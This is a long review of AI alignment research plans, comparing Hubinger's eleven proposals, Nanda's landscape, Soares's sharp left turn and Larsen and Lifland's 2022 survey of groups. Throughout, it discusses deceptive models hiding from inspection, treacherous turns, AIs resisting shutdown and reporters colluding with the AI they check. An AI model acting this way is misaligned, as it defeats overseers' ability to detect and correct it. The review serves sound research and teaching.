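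Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued that if alignment with one user fails to keep up with AI capabilities, the future will contain almost nothing of value. If it succeeds but alignment with society as a whole doesn't, a small group may gain absolute power, or rival groups may go to war. Kosoy thought that which problem deserves more work depends on how hard each is, how fast each will progress by default, and whether one has to come before the other. Kosoy wasn't convinced that the social problem should come first.

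Daniel Filan objected to the assumption that accountability is good by default, because regulation can protect established companies from competitors or reflect the views of people who know little about what they are regulating. Critch defended the European Union's data protection law as a first step toward governments deciding what companies may design their systems to do, but agreed that researchers should only support demands that are actually legitimate.

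Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that a lack of technology was the obstacle to regulating AI. Regulators already make such companies document every step of development, and can keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough. He thought they could do the same for powerful AI without new research in interpretability, fairness or accountability. His argument weakens the case for three of Critch's five highest-scoring areas, although better tools could let a regulator check the system itself as well as the paperwork.

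### The authors' later work

Critch answered Kosoy in a 2021 follow-up post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It gives examples of many people and AI systems interacting in ways that lead to extinction. Critch said such processes made up most of the probability he gave to human extinction from advanced AI. This claim is stronger than any in the joint report, which deliberately made no forecast.

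By 2022 Critch was working on the start-up Encultured, and Krueger was running a university laboratory. Both continued to write about risks that don't depend on one AI system being misaligned. In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Stuart Russell classify large-scale risks by whose actions cause them, whether those people are united, and whether they act deliberately. Their categories include harm from unexpected interactions among many AI systems, which is close to type 1a.

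Krueger and five co-authors wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which develops a broader version of economic displacement. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that steady improvements in AI could erode people's influence over the economy, culture and government, which serve people partly because they depend on human labour and participation. In 2020 Krueger had disagreed with Critch about whether companies would solve the one-user problem in time, but the 2025 argument does not depend on companies failing to solve it.

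## Overviews of whole plans by Hubinger, Nanda and Soares

Critch scored research areas one at a time, which doesn't show whether any combination of them would produce a safe system. Evan Hubinger, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares started from the end result instead. Hubinger compared eleven ways to build safe advanced AI. Nanda sorted research by why people expected it to help, and Soares asked whether plans at the time dealt with one particular difficulty.

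### Hubinger's four tests

Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, thought that most writing about proposals such as debate concentrated on outer alignment and rarely compared one proposal with another. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, puts each proposal through the same four tests:

- Outer alignment: if the model really did optimise for its training objective, would people like the result?
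- Inner alignment: how can developers make sure that training produces a model that is trying to achieve that objective?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead afford to train a system this way without losing the lead?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do?

The tests of training and performance competitiveness cover different parts of what Christiano called the alignment tax. Suppose a team is a year ahead of its nearest rival. A safe training method would pass the training test if it took eight extra months but fail if it took eighteen. A method that takes no extra time can still fail the performance test if it produces a system that only proves theorems when customers want one that runs a factory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) kept this distinction but renamed the training test "implementation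 competitiveness".

Hubinger included competitiveness because doing nothing is also safe, in that it can't directly cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't reduce the risk from everyone else. A safe system could reduce that risk by showing other developers how to build one or by helping with later alignment research. It could also give its owners a decisive advantage, which they could use to make the world safer. This account of impact is clearer than those in most of the earlier lists, though each route would need several more steps to work.

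The paper covers only plans to build advanced AI directly with machine learning. It leaves out the search for a different kind of AI, which MIRI was pursuing at the time, and global agreements not to build advanced AI. Hubinger warns that these are his own versions of the proposals and that their inventors might not endorse them.

### The eleven proposals

Many of the proposals use "transparency tools", Hubinger's term for interpretability tools. Five use relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic and training pushes that estimate down.

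| Proposal | Basic idea | One of Hubinger's doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning + transparency tools | Train agents where honesty and cooperation pay off, then inspect them | They may cooperate with each other but not with people |
| Imitative amplification + intermittent oversight | Train a model to imitate a person who has help from an earlier model, and inspect it at intervals | A deceptive model may learn to hide between inspections |
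| Imitative amplification + relaxed adversarial training | Do the same, but train the model to pass the inspection | It may pass without being safe |
| Approval-based amplification + relaxed adversarial training | Train the model to win the assisted person's approval | It may offer convincing but bad ideas |
| Microscope AI | Train a model to predict data, then study the model to learn about the data | Knowledge may be no substitute for systems that act |
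| STEM AI | Train only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that the model doesn't learn about people | It can't help with alignment research |
| Narrow reward modelling + transparency tools | Learn a reward for one task from human feedback, and stop the agent in unfamiliar situations | The system may be too narrow to be useful |
| Recursive reward modelling + relaxed adversarial training | Use agents trained on human feedback to help people judge the next agents | The models may compete to control the final answer |
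| Debate + transparency tools | Have two copies of a model argue before a human judge and inspect each other | The truth may be harder to defend than a falsehood |
| Amplification with an extra reinforcement learning objective + relaxed adversarial training | Also reward the model when its answers help a person do well in some environment | It may learn to trick the person |
| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning + relaxed adversarial training | Train a separate agent, teach the main model to explain it, then discard the agent | The agent may do harm before anyone discards it |

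### Imitative amplification through the four tests

Let Amp(M) stand for a person answering questions with help from a model M. Developers train a new model to imitate Amp(M), give the person this new model to consult, and repeat. With perfect imitation and unlimited training, the process settles on a model M* for which

M* = Amp(M*)

Christiano's name for this limit is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is the enormous tree of people that Shah's review also discussed.

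Outer alignment depends on whether such a tree would give safe answers. Hubinger sees some reason for hope, because the tree contains only people, whose actions developers can control. Some of those people might still follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

Inner alignment in this proposal depends on the overseer, a person with access to an earlier version of the model. The overseer uses transparency tools and searches for inputs that make the new model misbehave. The overseer is at least as strong as the system the model learned to imitate, but the model might become stronger than that system. Even a model weaker than the overseer might hide its deception, if hiding it is easier than detecting it.

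Hubinger therefore suggests checking for myopia, a simpler property than deception. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as how close the answer is to the one HCH would give, rather than for the answer's consequences. A model that behaves well now so that people will trust it later is choosing by consequences, so an overseer who could verify that a model is myopic would have ruled out this kind of deception.

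The version with relaxed adversarial training applies this check throughout training, which could stop deception from starting. With intermittent oversight, the model may already be deceptive when the overseer checks it. But training a model to pass a check can also teach it to look safe, so neither version is clearly better.

On training competitiveness, Hubinger expects imitation of human language to work well for tasks like general decision-making and badly for fine motor control. The method would also fail if its models were so opaque that they never passed inspection. Its performance depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, that a tree of people can do any task that matters.

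### What the comparison adds

Hubinger doesn't give scores or name a winner, and most of the verdicts depend on facts that nobody knew in 2020. The comparison still shows how a change that helps on one test can hurt on another. For example, people are often better at recognising a good idea than at producing one, so a model trained for approval could outperform one trained to imitate. However, while the limit of imitation is a tree of people, the limit of training for approval is a tree that also contains models trained to win the approval of the people below them, and it is much harder to say what such a tree would do. Recursive reward modelling can also teach long-term strategies, but a model that plans over many steps is harder to check for myopia.

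Debate has an unusually strong theoretical case on performance. Hubinger cites a proof that, with cross-examination, arbitrarily strong debaters could convince a judge with limited time of the answer to any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked in exponential time. The comparable results for approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling reach only NP, where checking takes polynomial time. For a problem of length 100, that is roughly the difference between 2¹⁰⁰ steps (about 10³⁰) and 100² steps (10,000). But Hubinger thinks the practical difference may be very small, because no real model is arbitrarily strong.

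STEM AI shows that the four tests are not enough to judge a proposal. A system that cured major diseases could satisfy much of the demand for advanced AI, and its ignorance of human psychology would make it worse at deceiving people. But that ignorance would also prevent it from helping to align other systems. Its inventions might make dangerous AI easier to build but no easier to align.

Hubinger also says that all four components are necessary, yet he expects microscope AI and STEM AI to fail the outer alignment test in the theoretical limit. He keeps both on the list because inspection might prevent the bad behaviour in practice. The tests are therefore more useful as questions to ask about a proposal than as pass-or-fail criteria.

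### Do all eleven depend on interpretability?

Larsen and Lifland wrote in 2022 that every known way to prevent deception and inner alignment failure requires interpretability, and that all eleven of Hubinger's proposals take this approach. The second claim is nearly right. Six of the proposals explicitly include transparency tools in their basic design. The other five use relaxed adversarial training, and in most of them Hubinger expects the overseer to use transparency tools.

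Two cases are less clear. For approval-based amplification, Hubinger mentions inspecting the model's internals only as a possible part of the oversight. For amplification with an extra reinforcement learning objective, he describes the overseer as looking for inputs that cause failures. But both would probably require verifying something like myopia, which concerns how a model chooses its answers and would be hard to establish from the answers alone.

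Hubinger chose which version of each proposal to present and added inner alignment methods to proposals that had mostly been about outer alignment, so the eleven proposals are not independent evidence for interpretability. DeepMind's original paper on recursive reward modelling, for instance, treated feedback on a model's internal reasoning as optional. The list also doesn't cover every proposal, so it can't show that no other solution exists.

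Hubinger also did not think that the tools would necessarily work. For the proposal that combines them with ordinary reinforcement learning, he thought inspection after training could plausibly catch a model that had learned a mistaken proxy for its objective, but was unlikely to catch one that was actively trying to fool the tools.

### Nanda's division by motivation

Hubinger's readers needed to know the field already. Neel Nanda had found it confusing to enter and wanted to help other newcomers. Nanda, in *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, a longer draft of an overview published in December 2021, asks what people need to do to make the development of AGI safer. The draft divides research by five kinds of answer:

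- Addressing threat models: choose a specific way that AI could cause a catastrophe and work on preventing it.
- Agendas to build safe AGI: make a plan for building it, then test the plan and look for its limits.
- Robustly good approaches: do work that seems useful in many possible futures, without relying on one story about what goes wrong.
- Deconfusion: clear up basic concepts first, as MIRI hoped to do.
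- Field-building: attract and train more researchers, so that a capable community exists when people know better what to do.

Nanda sorted research by motivation because methods alone don't explain why the field looks varied. One researcher might write papers on decision theory while another trains a language model to summarise text. Both might be trying to make AGI safe, but with different beliefs about what it will be like and what could go wrong. Shah's talk had also grouped research by the worry behind it, but Nanda's scheme includes people who have no specific worry or think it is too early to choose one.

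The draft describes three main threat models. In a treacherous turn, an AI with the wrong goals behaves well until it has enough power to take over. In Christiano's "you get what you measure" scenario, society trains AI on easily measured stand-ins for what people want, then comes to depend on it too heavily to change course. The third is Critch's worry that many people and AI systems will fail to coordinate. Nanda mentions a survey in which researchers rated five threat models about equally plausible on average, though individuals often disagreed strongly. If so, an overview built around any one threat model would have misrepresented much of the field.

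The threat models also overlap. One reader pointed out that Christiano's scenario includes AI systems that resist attempts to fix them, which looks a lot like a treacherous turn. Nanda warned that much of the research would fit in several parts of the scheme.

The agendas Nanda chose were iterated amplification, debate and Stuart Russell's work on assistance games, and he referred readers to Hubinger for others. He described the agendas as "a series of confusions to explore and assumptions to test", since none was close to a complete plan. This usefully corrects any survey of whole plans, because someone can work productively on debate without believing that it alone would make advanced AI safe.

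Nanda's main "robustly good" approaches are interpretability, robustness and forecasting, meaning that many rough arguments favour them, though they could still do harm. This makes the case for them hard to analyse, but a single error is less likely to ruin it. Critch had given robustness a helpfulness score of 1 because companies would pay for it anyway. Nanda thought it valuable because developers don't want to cause disasters, so a disaster would probably come from a system that did well in training and then behaved badly in use.

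Sorting by motivation only partly works for this category. Nanda says that researchers may agree on how to make progress in these areas while having "wildly different motivations". The category therefore groups some of the field's most popular work mostly by method, and a reader can't tell from it what each interpretability researcher's work is for.

The draft ends with four kinds of belief that often determine which work people choose: beliefs about when AGI will arrive, whether it will resemble current machine learning, how sudden the change will be, and how hard alignment is. Nanda never finished the full version and now labels the draft "extremely out of date".

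### The sharp left turn

The most important of these beliefs for Nate Soares was that AI will change suddenly in a way that breaks its alignment. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he predicts that at some point an AI will start working well in areas far outside its training. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and expects the system's good behaviour not to carry over.

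The argument depends on a difference between abilities and goals. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate reasoning, because the same logic applies everywhere. A system that gets close to good general reasoning will therefore tend to get better at it. But good reasoning works for almost any goal, so the system's goals have no similar tendency to move towards what people want. The incentive to resist correction, which MIRI's 2014 agenda had described, also works against any training to accept being switched off.

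Soares imagines a company that trains its AI in games to let certain characters remove it, not to strip-mine in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training goes well, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. After the left turn, the AI's skills still work in the real world, but it is no longer willing to be shut down.

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but when people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception instead of making reproduction their goal. He adds that people didn't need to redesign their own brains to overtake other animals, so an AI might not need to improve itself either.

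A single case is weak evidence, particularly since developers, unlike evolution, can look for bad goals during training. Soares accepts that this gives people a better chance. He also admits that the theory has the "inconvenient property" that sceptics will probably see little new evidence for it until it is too late. He would worry less if researchers gained a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined the theory, or if AI passed certain levels of ability without a left turn. But he couldn't specify those levels in advance, which makes the prediction hard to test.

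### Soares's verdicts on other plans

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Soares asked whether each plan would keep an AI aligned through this change. The post consists mostly of short dialogues with named researchers. Soares wrote both sides and warned that he might misrepresent the researchers, so their own writing is a better guide to how they would answer.

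One dialogue is with Ryan Greenblatt about eliciting latent knowledge, a research problem from Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The aim is to train a second system, a reporter, that reveals what a powerful AI believes. If the reporter shows that the AI is beginning to consider deception, developers can train it not to. Soares's version of Greenblatt argues that if an optimisation process can create an intelligent system, a similar process should be able to decode it.

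Soares makes three objections:

1. The AI may gain its new abilities outside training, much as people gained most of their technology through culture instead of genes. Further training may then be too slow to correct it.
2. The AI may develop concepts that the reporter can't translate. Someone who had learned to read the visual cortex of animals would struggle with a human thinking about topology.
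3. A reporter that did keep up would itself be a very capable AI, and developers would have to keep it honest through its own left turn.

The last objection is the hardest to answer, because improving the reporter makes the problem worse. The first is less decisive, because knowledge that an AI builds up outside its parameters, for example in notes, might be easier for people to read than the parameters.

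Larsen and Lifland give the most direct reason for optimism in their account of Christiano's plan. Each training step changes a model only slightly, so a model that has just become misaligned won't be very misaligned. A good reporter could detect the problem, and the next step could correct it. Soares and the plan's supporters therefore disagree mainly about whether dangerous changes happen in small steps during training.

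Soares's verdict on Nanda is about interpretability, which he says would solve the hard problem only if the tools still worked on difficult concepts after the left turn, the AI's design let people direct it towards a chosen concept, and the tools gave them enough understanding to do so. He doubts all three, but he still wants people to put more effort into interpretability and expects it to make some other plan work better.

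Nanda's case for interpretability, written before the critique, doesn't depend on those three conditions. Nanda hoped it would reveal differences between networks that perform equally well in training, and give developers a last chance to spot misalignment before release. It might also help rival groups cooperate, and let researchers learn from real examples of misaligned systems. Some of these benefits could come from tools far weaker than the ones Soares describes. Later work has moved further from Soares's standard. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists Nanda under "pragmatic interpretability", which applies lightweight tools to specific safety problems without trying to reverse-engineer a whole model.

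### Is one test fair?

Soares says that solving this problem is necessary but not sufficient, and that working on other real problems is worthwhile. He was checking whether anyone was working on a danger he thought every successful plan would have to address. That is a reasonable question to ask about a whole field, even if most projects in it have other aims. Using the answers to rank projects would be unfair, since a "no" for interpretability doesn't mean people should do less of it.

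Soares's treatment of plans that avoid the problem is harder to defend. John Wentworth was looking for objective facts about which concepts are useful, which might help people identify the concepts inside an unfamiliar mind. Soares doubted that this would succeed but thought it attacked the real problem. Eric Drexler wanted people to use many limited AI services, so that nobody would need one system with dangerous general abilities. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who helped edit the post, asked why Drexler's ideas didn't also count as attacking the problem. Soares replied that Drexler was trying to avoid it, and predicted that someone else's more general AI would end the world first.

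That prediction may be right, but it is a separate argument about competition. If limited services were enough, they would reduce the risk just as well as a solution would. Hubinger's tests suit such cases better because they explicitly include whether a narrower system would be competitive.

The dialogue with Hubinger has a similar weakness. Soares's version of Hubinger wants to find a training method that makes AI both capable and aligned, then publish it so that everyone will use it. Soares objects that this adds two requirements to a problem nobody has solved. That is true, but Hubinger had argued in 2020 that an aligned system won't reduce the risk if nobody can afford to build it, and someone has to meet that requirement too.

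Soares also says in several of his verdicts that a plan assumes the problem away. This is a fair complaint about someone who expects a left turn and has no answer to it, but it is much weaker against researchers who doubt that one will happen and whose plans openly depend on AI changing gradually.

People still disagree about whether capabilities generalise further than alignment. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite view, that alignment generalises further. It attributes part of the disagreement to how much people expect AI to learn on its own rather than under supervision, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith criticises a central argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. He instead wants developers to control AI systems' motivations and limit their options well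 enough to use the systems' work.

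## The 2022 overview of technical alignment groups

Soares had asked whether other people's plans dealt with one particular difficulty. A month later, in August 2022, Larsen and Lifland tried to describe what everyone in technical alignment was doing and why, keeping their own opinions separate. They spent about 75 hours on the post, which has 24 entries.

Larsen wrote about 85% of the post, mostly as a trainee in SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. Lifland wrote the rest and helped edit and structure it. None of the groups had endorsed the descriptions. Larsen and Lifland expected to get some things wrong and invoked Cunningham's Law, an internet saying that the best way to get the right answer is to post a wrong one. They kept revising the post until October.

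Larsen and Lifland disclosed ties to people they assessed. Larsen's mentor was John Wentworth, whose research has its own entry. Lifland had worked at Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. They warned that many of their opinions had "low resilience", meaning that new information could easily change them.

### The 24 entries

The post begins with a table of the problem each group works on, its approach and its size. The version below shortens the wording but keeps the question marks, which Larsen and Lifland used where they were unsure of a description.

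| Entry | Problem | Work | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | Systems that generalise wrongly in new situations | Find every way to extend a goal beyond the training data, then pick a safe one | 2–5 researchers |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Information inside models that people can't get at | Eliciting latent knowledge; tests for power-seeking | 3 researchers |
| Anthropic, an AI company | Outer alignment of language models (?) | Interpretability; helpful, honest and harmless models; AI help with alignment research | ~35? technical staff |
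| Brain-like AGI safety | Aligning AI that learns as brains do | Study how brains produce motives | ~4 researchers |
| Center for AI Safety | Involving machine-learning researchers; many technical problems | Research, benchmarks, contests and courses | 7–10 |
| CHAI | Mostly outer alignment | Assistance games; many independent projects | ~20? |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) | Futures with extreme suffering | Game theory | 5–10 |
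| Conjecture, an applied research company | Inner alignment | Interpretability; automating alignment research | ~20 |
| David Krueger | Goal misgeneralisation | Examples of it; how networks generalise | Lab with 7 students |
| DeepMind | Many | Debate, definitions of agency, threat models and more | ~20–25 on alignment |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Value alignment | Reward specification and norms | Academic lab |
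| Encultured | Poor coordination among many AI developers | A video game for testing AI | ~3 |
| Externalized reasoning oversight | Deception | Make a model reason in readable text, then check it | ~1 person for a summer |
| FHI | Agents' incentives (?) | Causal models of incentives | ~3 on this work |
| FAR | Many | Develop new agendas; provide engineers | 4 leaders, perhaps 5 engineers |
| MIRI | Many, including the sharp left turn | Mathematics of goals and agency | 11 research staff |
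| Jacob Steinhardt | Distributional shift | Conceptual alignment | Lab of 9 |
| OpenAI | Scalable oversight | Human feedback, then automated alignment research | 30 on alignment, 100 on capabilities |
| Ought | Scalable oversight | Supervise a system's steps instead of its results | 10 |
| Redwood Research | Inner alignment (?) | Interpretability; adversarial training | 12–15 research staff |
| Sam Bowman | Outer alignment of language models | Test datasets; a prize for tasks that larger models do worse | Academic lab |
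| Selection theorems (Wentworth) | Pointing a system at things in the world | Find which concepts and structures arise naturally | ~2 |
| Team Shard | Getting good values out of training | Study how rewards produce values | ~4–6 |
| Truthful AI | Deception | Standards and tests for truthfulness | ~10, one project |

The rows range from large companies to one person's summer project, so the number of rows is a poor measure of where most of the effort went. The dates beside the sizes are more informative, because they show that at least nine of the entries had started or gone public in 2021 or 2022. By comparison, two institutions had done nearly all the research in 2014.

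Three of the question marks are in the problem column, for Anthropic, FHI and Redwood. Even after looking into these groups, Larsen and Lifland weren't sure what problem each was trying to solve.

### Stated and guessed motivations

Each entry has a summary and usually an opinion from Larsen, with a separate opinion from Lifland where they differed or Lifland had something to add. Only five of the 24 entries also have a paragraph labelled "Motivation". In the others, the reasons for the work are part of the summary or missing.

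Some of the reasons come directly from the researchers. The entry on FAR, an organisation that helps people develop new research agendas, quotes Adam Gleave, a member of its board. Gleave writes that large groups were pursuing a few agendas, while many promising ideas belonged to single researchers or tiny teams who lacked institutional support. FAR planned to lend them engineers and invest more in whatever worked.

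Other reasons in the overview are Larsen's guesses. He wasn't sure what motivated Krueger's lab, but guessed that these projects were Krueger's best starts on solving alignment. The same could be said of almost any alignment researcher's projects, so the guess doesn't explain why Krueger's should help. Larsen inferred Hadfield-Menell's motivation from a PhD thesis and didn't know what the lab was doing at the time. He also guessed that Anthropic had published its work on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, partly to get mainstream researchers to read a safety-focused paper.

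Larsen usually marked guesses like these with "I think", "seems" or "I'm guessing". The table's short descriptions mostly omit these warnings, apart from the question marks.

### ARC and eliciting latent knowledge

The ARC entry has the most complete argument. It concerns the reporter that Soares had criticised, which is meant to reveal what a powerful AI, called the predictor, believes. The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask it questions that people can answer and reward it for matching their answers.

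Christiano's example of a pleasant village built in front of a camera shows why this may fail. Suppose people watch the video and say the village is doing well. One reporter translates the predictor's internal model of the world into answers. Another predicts what a person watching the video would say. Both give the same answers when people are right, but when people are fooled, only the second matches the training data. Larsen adds that the second may also be easier to learn, because a person is simpler to model than a powerful AI.

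Larsen thought Christiano's plan was to build a minimal AI that could help with safety research. A working reporter would keep that AI honest, either by letting developers train away deceptive thoughts as they appear or showing them when to stop.

Training against the reporter removes the deception it can detect, but also favours deception it misses. Developers can avoid this problem by using the reporter only as an alarm, but then they need another way to build a safe system. Larsen also worried that a reporter smarter than the predictor might cooperate with it or become dangerous itself. He compared such plans to relying on Godzilla to deal with another monster. He wasn't sure a solution existed even in theory, but considered this one of the most promising approaches because researchers could make progress on it and success would prevent deception.

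### OpenAI and automated research

OpenAI's safety team also wanted a fairly limited aligned AI that would help solve the rest of the problem. Its main tool was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the ratings become the model's reward. Jan Leike, who led the team, thought the central difficulty was that people can't rate what they don't understand. The team proposed having AI systems help people judge other AI systems, in a hierarchy with humans at the bottom. It was testing this by training models to summarise books and criticise their own work.

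Larsen objected that nearly all of this concerned outer alignment. He argued that a deceptive model would earn good ratings too, and then help design its successor. He also thought the plan needed AI to improve very slowly, so that a system could be useful for alignment research before it became dangerous. In its own account of the plan, part of which dmm (2022) copied to a personal blog, OpenAI raised the related concern that the least capable models that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous unless they were aligned.

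Larsen was much keener on Conjecture's plan to automate alignment research than on OpenAI's, and explained why in a footnote. Conjecture wanted to use a language model trained only to predict text. Prompting such a model conditions its probability distribution on the opening text, so it produces a likely continuation and need not be pursuing any goal in the world. OpenAI would train its systems with rewards, which Larsen expected to produce agents with goals and reasons to seek power. He accepted that a pure text predictor could also go wrong, for instance if it simulated a character who tried to escape, but expected this only from more capable models.

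Six of the 24 entries involve using AI to help with alignment research: ARC, OpenAI, Conjecture, Anthropic, Ought and Team Shard. This is hard to see from the problem column, which lists them under five different problems. If AI becomes useful for alignment research only once it is too dangerous to use, at least part of the argument for each of the six fails.

### Wentworth and selection theorems

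Larsen gives Wentworth's plan in four steps: resolving basic confusions about agency, building an AI that learns human values and optimises for them, "...", and "profit!"

Wentworth was working on the first step through selection theorems, which describe the kinds of agent that tend to survive a selection process such as evolution, a market or the training of a neural network. He started from things that already exist, including bacteria and markets, and asked what they have in common, whereas MIRI's theorists wrote down properties they wanted and then looked for mathematics that satisfied them.

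One possible answer is modularity. Animals have organs and companies have departments, so neural networks may have distinct parts too, although researchers had found them hard to identify. Another is a shared set of concepts. People in very different cultures use categories like "tree" and "person", and according to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many kinds of mind will arrive at similar ones. If that holds for AI, designers could refer to a person without defining one in terms of atoms. It would also largely solve the ontology identification problem from MIRI's 2014 agenda, in which it becomes unclear what an AI's goal refers to once the AI adopts a new theory of physics.

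Larsen liked both ideas but warned that concepts depend on the environment, and an AI's training may be very unlike a human childhood. He also suggested that a very strong form of the hypothesis might apply to goals, with cooperation prevailing in many environments. One reader replied that this was almost certainly false for ethics. Another pointed out that an AI could share people's concept of ethics without caring about it. The hypothesis would therefore help developers describe a goal to an AI, but they would still have to get the AI to adopt it.

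Larsen seems to judge Wentworth more gently than he judges other theorists. He put the chance that work on logic and decision theory would help with alignment below 10%, and elsewhere doubted that theory would connect with deep learning in time. Wentworth's plan also has to finish before advanced AI arrives, but Larsen gave no estimate of its chances. He may have thought Wentworth's work was more closely linked to present neural networks, since he hoped that finding modules would help with interpretability. He may also have been kinder because Wentworth was his mentor.

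### Corrections from the groups

Soon after the post appeared, readers pointed out that it was missing FAR, FHI's work on causal models, and the labs of Krueger, Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and Bowman. The final version includes all six, which make up a quarter of its entries.

Other corrections changed what the post said about a group:

- **DeepMind.** Larsen had written that he didn't know much about its technical alignment work. Shah listed eight lines of research that the teams had pursued since late 2020, two of them still unpublished, and then three more that the post hadn't mentioned. He added that the teams had no single agenda. Krakovna supplied the staff estimate and the work on threat models.
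- **Center for AI Safety.** Larsen rewrote the entry slightly after Thomas Woodside, who worked there, commented. Woodside thought the original was fairly good for an outsider.
- **CLR.** Jesse Clifton said that "foundational game theory research" was too narrow. The entry now mentions coordination between AI systems similar to current ones, malevolent people and forecasting, but the table still has the old phrase. Clifton also asked for a clearer separation between CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which shares some staff but has a broader mission.
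- **Truthful AI.** A reader wrote that its researchers didn't see it as a solution to alignment. According to Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of those researchers, the aim was to make society better at solving hard problems, including alignment.

Truthful AI is the clearest case where Larsen misdescribed how work was meant to help. He thinks deception comes from powerful, misaligned AI, so people have to fix that cause. This is a reasonable objection to a plan for aligning AI, but Cotton-Barratt wasn't proposing such a plan. Larsen added this correction but kept his objection, saying that he was confused about how the work would help society.

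These cases can't give an error rate, because the people who commented were not a random sample. A group that didn't comment may have agreed with its entry or never read it. One reader said that Anthropic was also working on inner alignment but hadn't published the results, so outsiders couldn't have learned this from its publications. Outsiders could quickly correct staff numbers and topics once somebody told them. Purposes took more explaining, and for Truthful AI the explanation didn't fully change the assessment.

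Shorter descriptions had the same problem. *Alignment Org Cheat Sheet*, which Akash wrote with Larsen's help in September 2022, summarized each group's work in one sentence beginning with "Let's". An Anthropic employee replied that the sentence about the company was "missing the point pretty badly" and left out most of its work. Akash made small changes and linked to the reply, but didn't see how the original had missed the point. The two also disagreed about whether Anthropic was speeding up AI capabilities, which Akash thought was still open to debate. Some disputes of this kind are about whether a group's approach works, and the group's own account isn't enough to settle them.

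### Lifland's estimate for Ought

Ought hoped to have an impact in two ways. Its AI research assistant, Elicit, might help alignment and governance researchers think better. Ought also wanted AI developers to supervise the process by which a system reaches an answer, not just reward good results. A system that people supervise step by step has less opportunity to exploit a flawed measure of success. Ought argued that the choice was urgent because the industry might settle on either approach and then not change.

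Lifland was fairly optimistic about the research assistant, though unsure whether speeding up science in general was good. The case for process-based supervision looked much weaker, because it needed three things to be true:

1. Process-based systems can compete with systems trained directly on results, all the way to AGI: 10%.
2. They are also much better aligned while being just as capable: 3%.
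3. Ought builds AGI or strongly influences whoever does: 1%.

As in the chain for Barnes's tests, each figure assumes that the earlier steps held, so multiplying them gives the chance of all three:

0.10 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00003, or 0.003%

That is about one chance in 33,000. The multiplication needs the conditions because the steps probably aren't independent. For example, if process-based supervision proved both competitive and much safer, AI companies would have a good reason to listen to Ought. The 1% should already include that effect, so it is very pessimistic.

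Lifland called the figures "off the cuff", and small changes to each one add up quickly:

| Assumption | Chance that all three hold |
|---|---|
| Lifland's figures | 0.003% |
| Third step raised to 10% | 0.03% |
| Every step three times as likely | 0.081% |
| Every step a third as likely | about 0.0001% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 729. Estimates of probabilities this small can easily be off by a factor of three in either direction, so the product is much less precise than it looks.

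Even a 0.003% chance of success might justify the work. Lifland valued that chance at $17 million to $167 million, assuming a 50% existential risk from AI and using a proposed fund's price for reducing such risks. Applying the same factor of three to every step widens the range to about $0.6 million to $4.5 billion. The calculation also assumes that success on all three steps would remove the whole risk, and it leaves out partial successes, such as a company adopting some of the methods without much influence from Ought.

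A reader made a more basic objection to the third step. Every alignment group has to influence the people who build AGI, and even DeepMind's safety researchers have to persuade the rest of DeepMind. Lifland counted this step against Ought, but the post contains no similar calculation for the other groups, so readers can't use the 0.003% to rank Ought below them.

### The two charts

A chart in an appendix places the groups by how hard they think alignment is and by whether they would rather automate alignment research or solve the problem directly. The positions are meant to reflect the typical view of each group's leaders. Larsen and Lifland called them "our best guesses and nothing more" and asked readers not to share the chart widely, for instance on Twitter. Krakovna told them to put DeepMind's alignment team under "fairly hard", which meant a 10–50% chance of catastrophe.

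Using the chance of catastrophe to measure difficulty mixes the question of how hard it is to find good alignment methods with the question of how well people will coordinate. In their 2020 podcast, Shlegeris was slightly more optimistic than Shah about finding good methods, but he thought a catastrophe was ten times as likely, mainly because he expected people to coordinate badly. On this chart, Shlegeris would seem to find alignment much harder than Shah does.

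The other comparison is a small table of whether groups mostly think about how to align powerful AI or mostly experiment with existing systems:

| Mostly conceptual | Mixed | Mostly applied |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, Wentworth, ARC | Team Shard, CHAI, DeepMind | Conjecture, Encultured, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood, Ought |

The scale covers only half of the entries and describes methods better than aims. ARC and OpenAI are at opposite ends of it, although by Larsen's account both wanted to build a limited AI that would help with alignment. ARC's projects also differed from each other, since Beth Barnes was testing language models while Christiano worked on theory.

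### The beliefs behind the opinions

Larsen gave a summary of his general views so that readers could see where his opinions came from. Together with the numbers in the entries, it explains many of the verdicts:

| Question | Larsen | Lifland | Effect on the opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will deep learning scale to AGI? | ~95% | over 80% | Both doubt that assistance games will help |
| When will AGI arrive? | median ~10 years | median ~25–30 years | Larsen thinks most theory will come too late; Lifland is kinder to Conjecture's work on research methods |
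| How likely is a catastrophe from AI? | ~70% | ~45% | Larsen puts great value on delay |
| How likely is a future of extreme suffering? | under 1%, for the kind that agents cause deliberately | ~5% | Both are sceptical of CLR |

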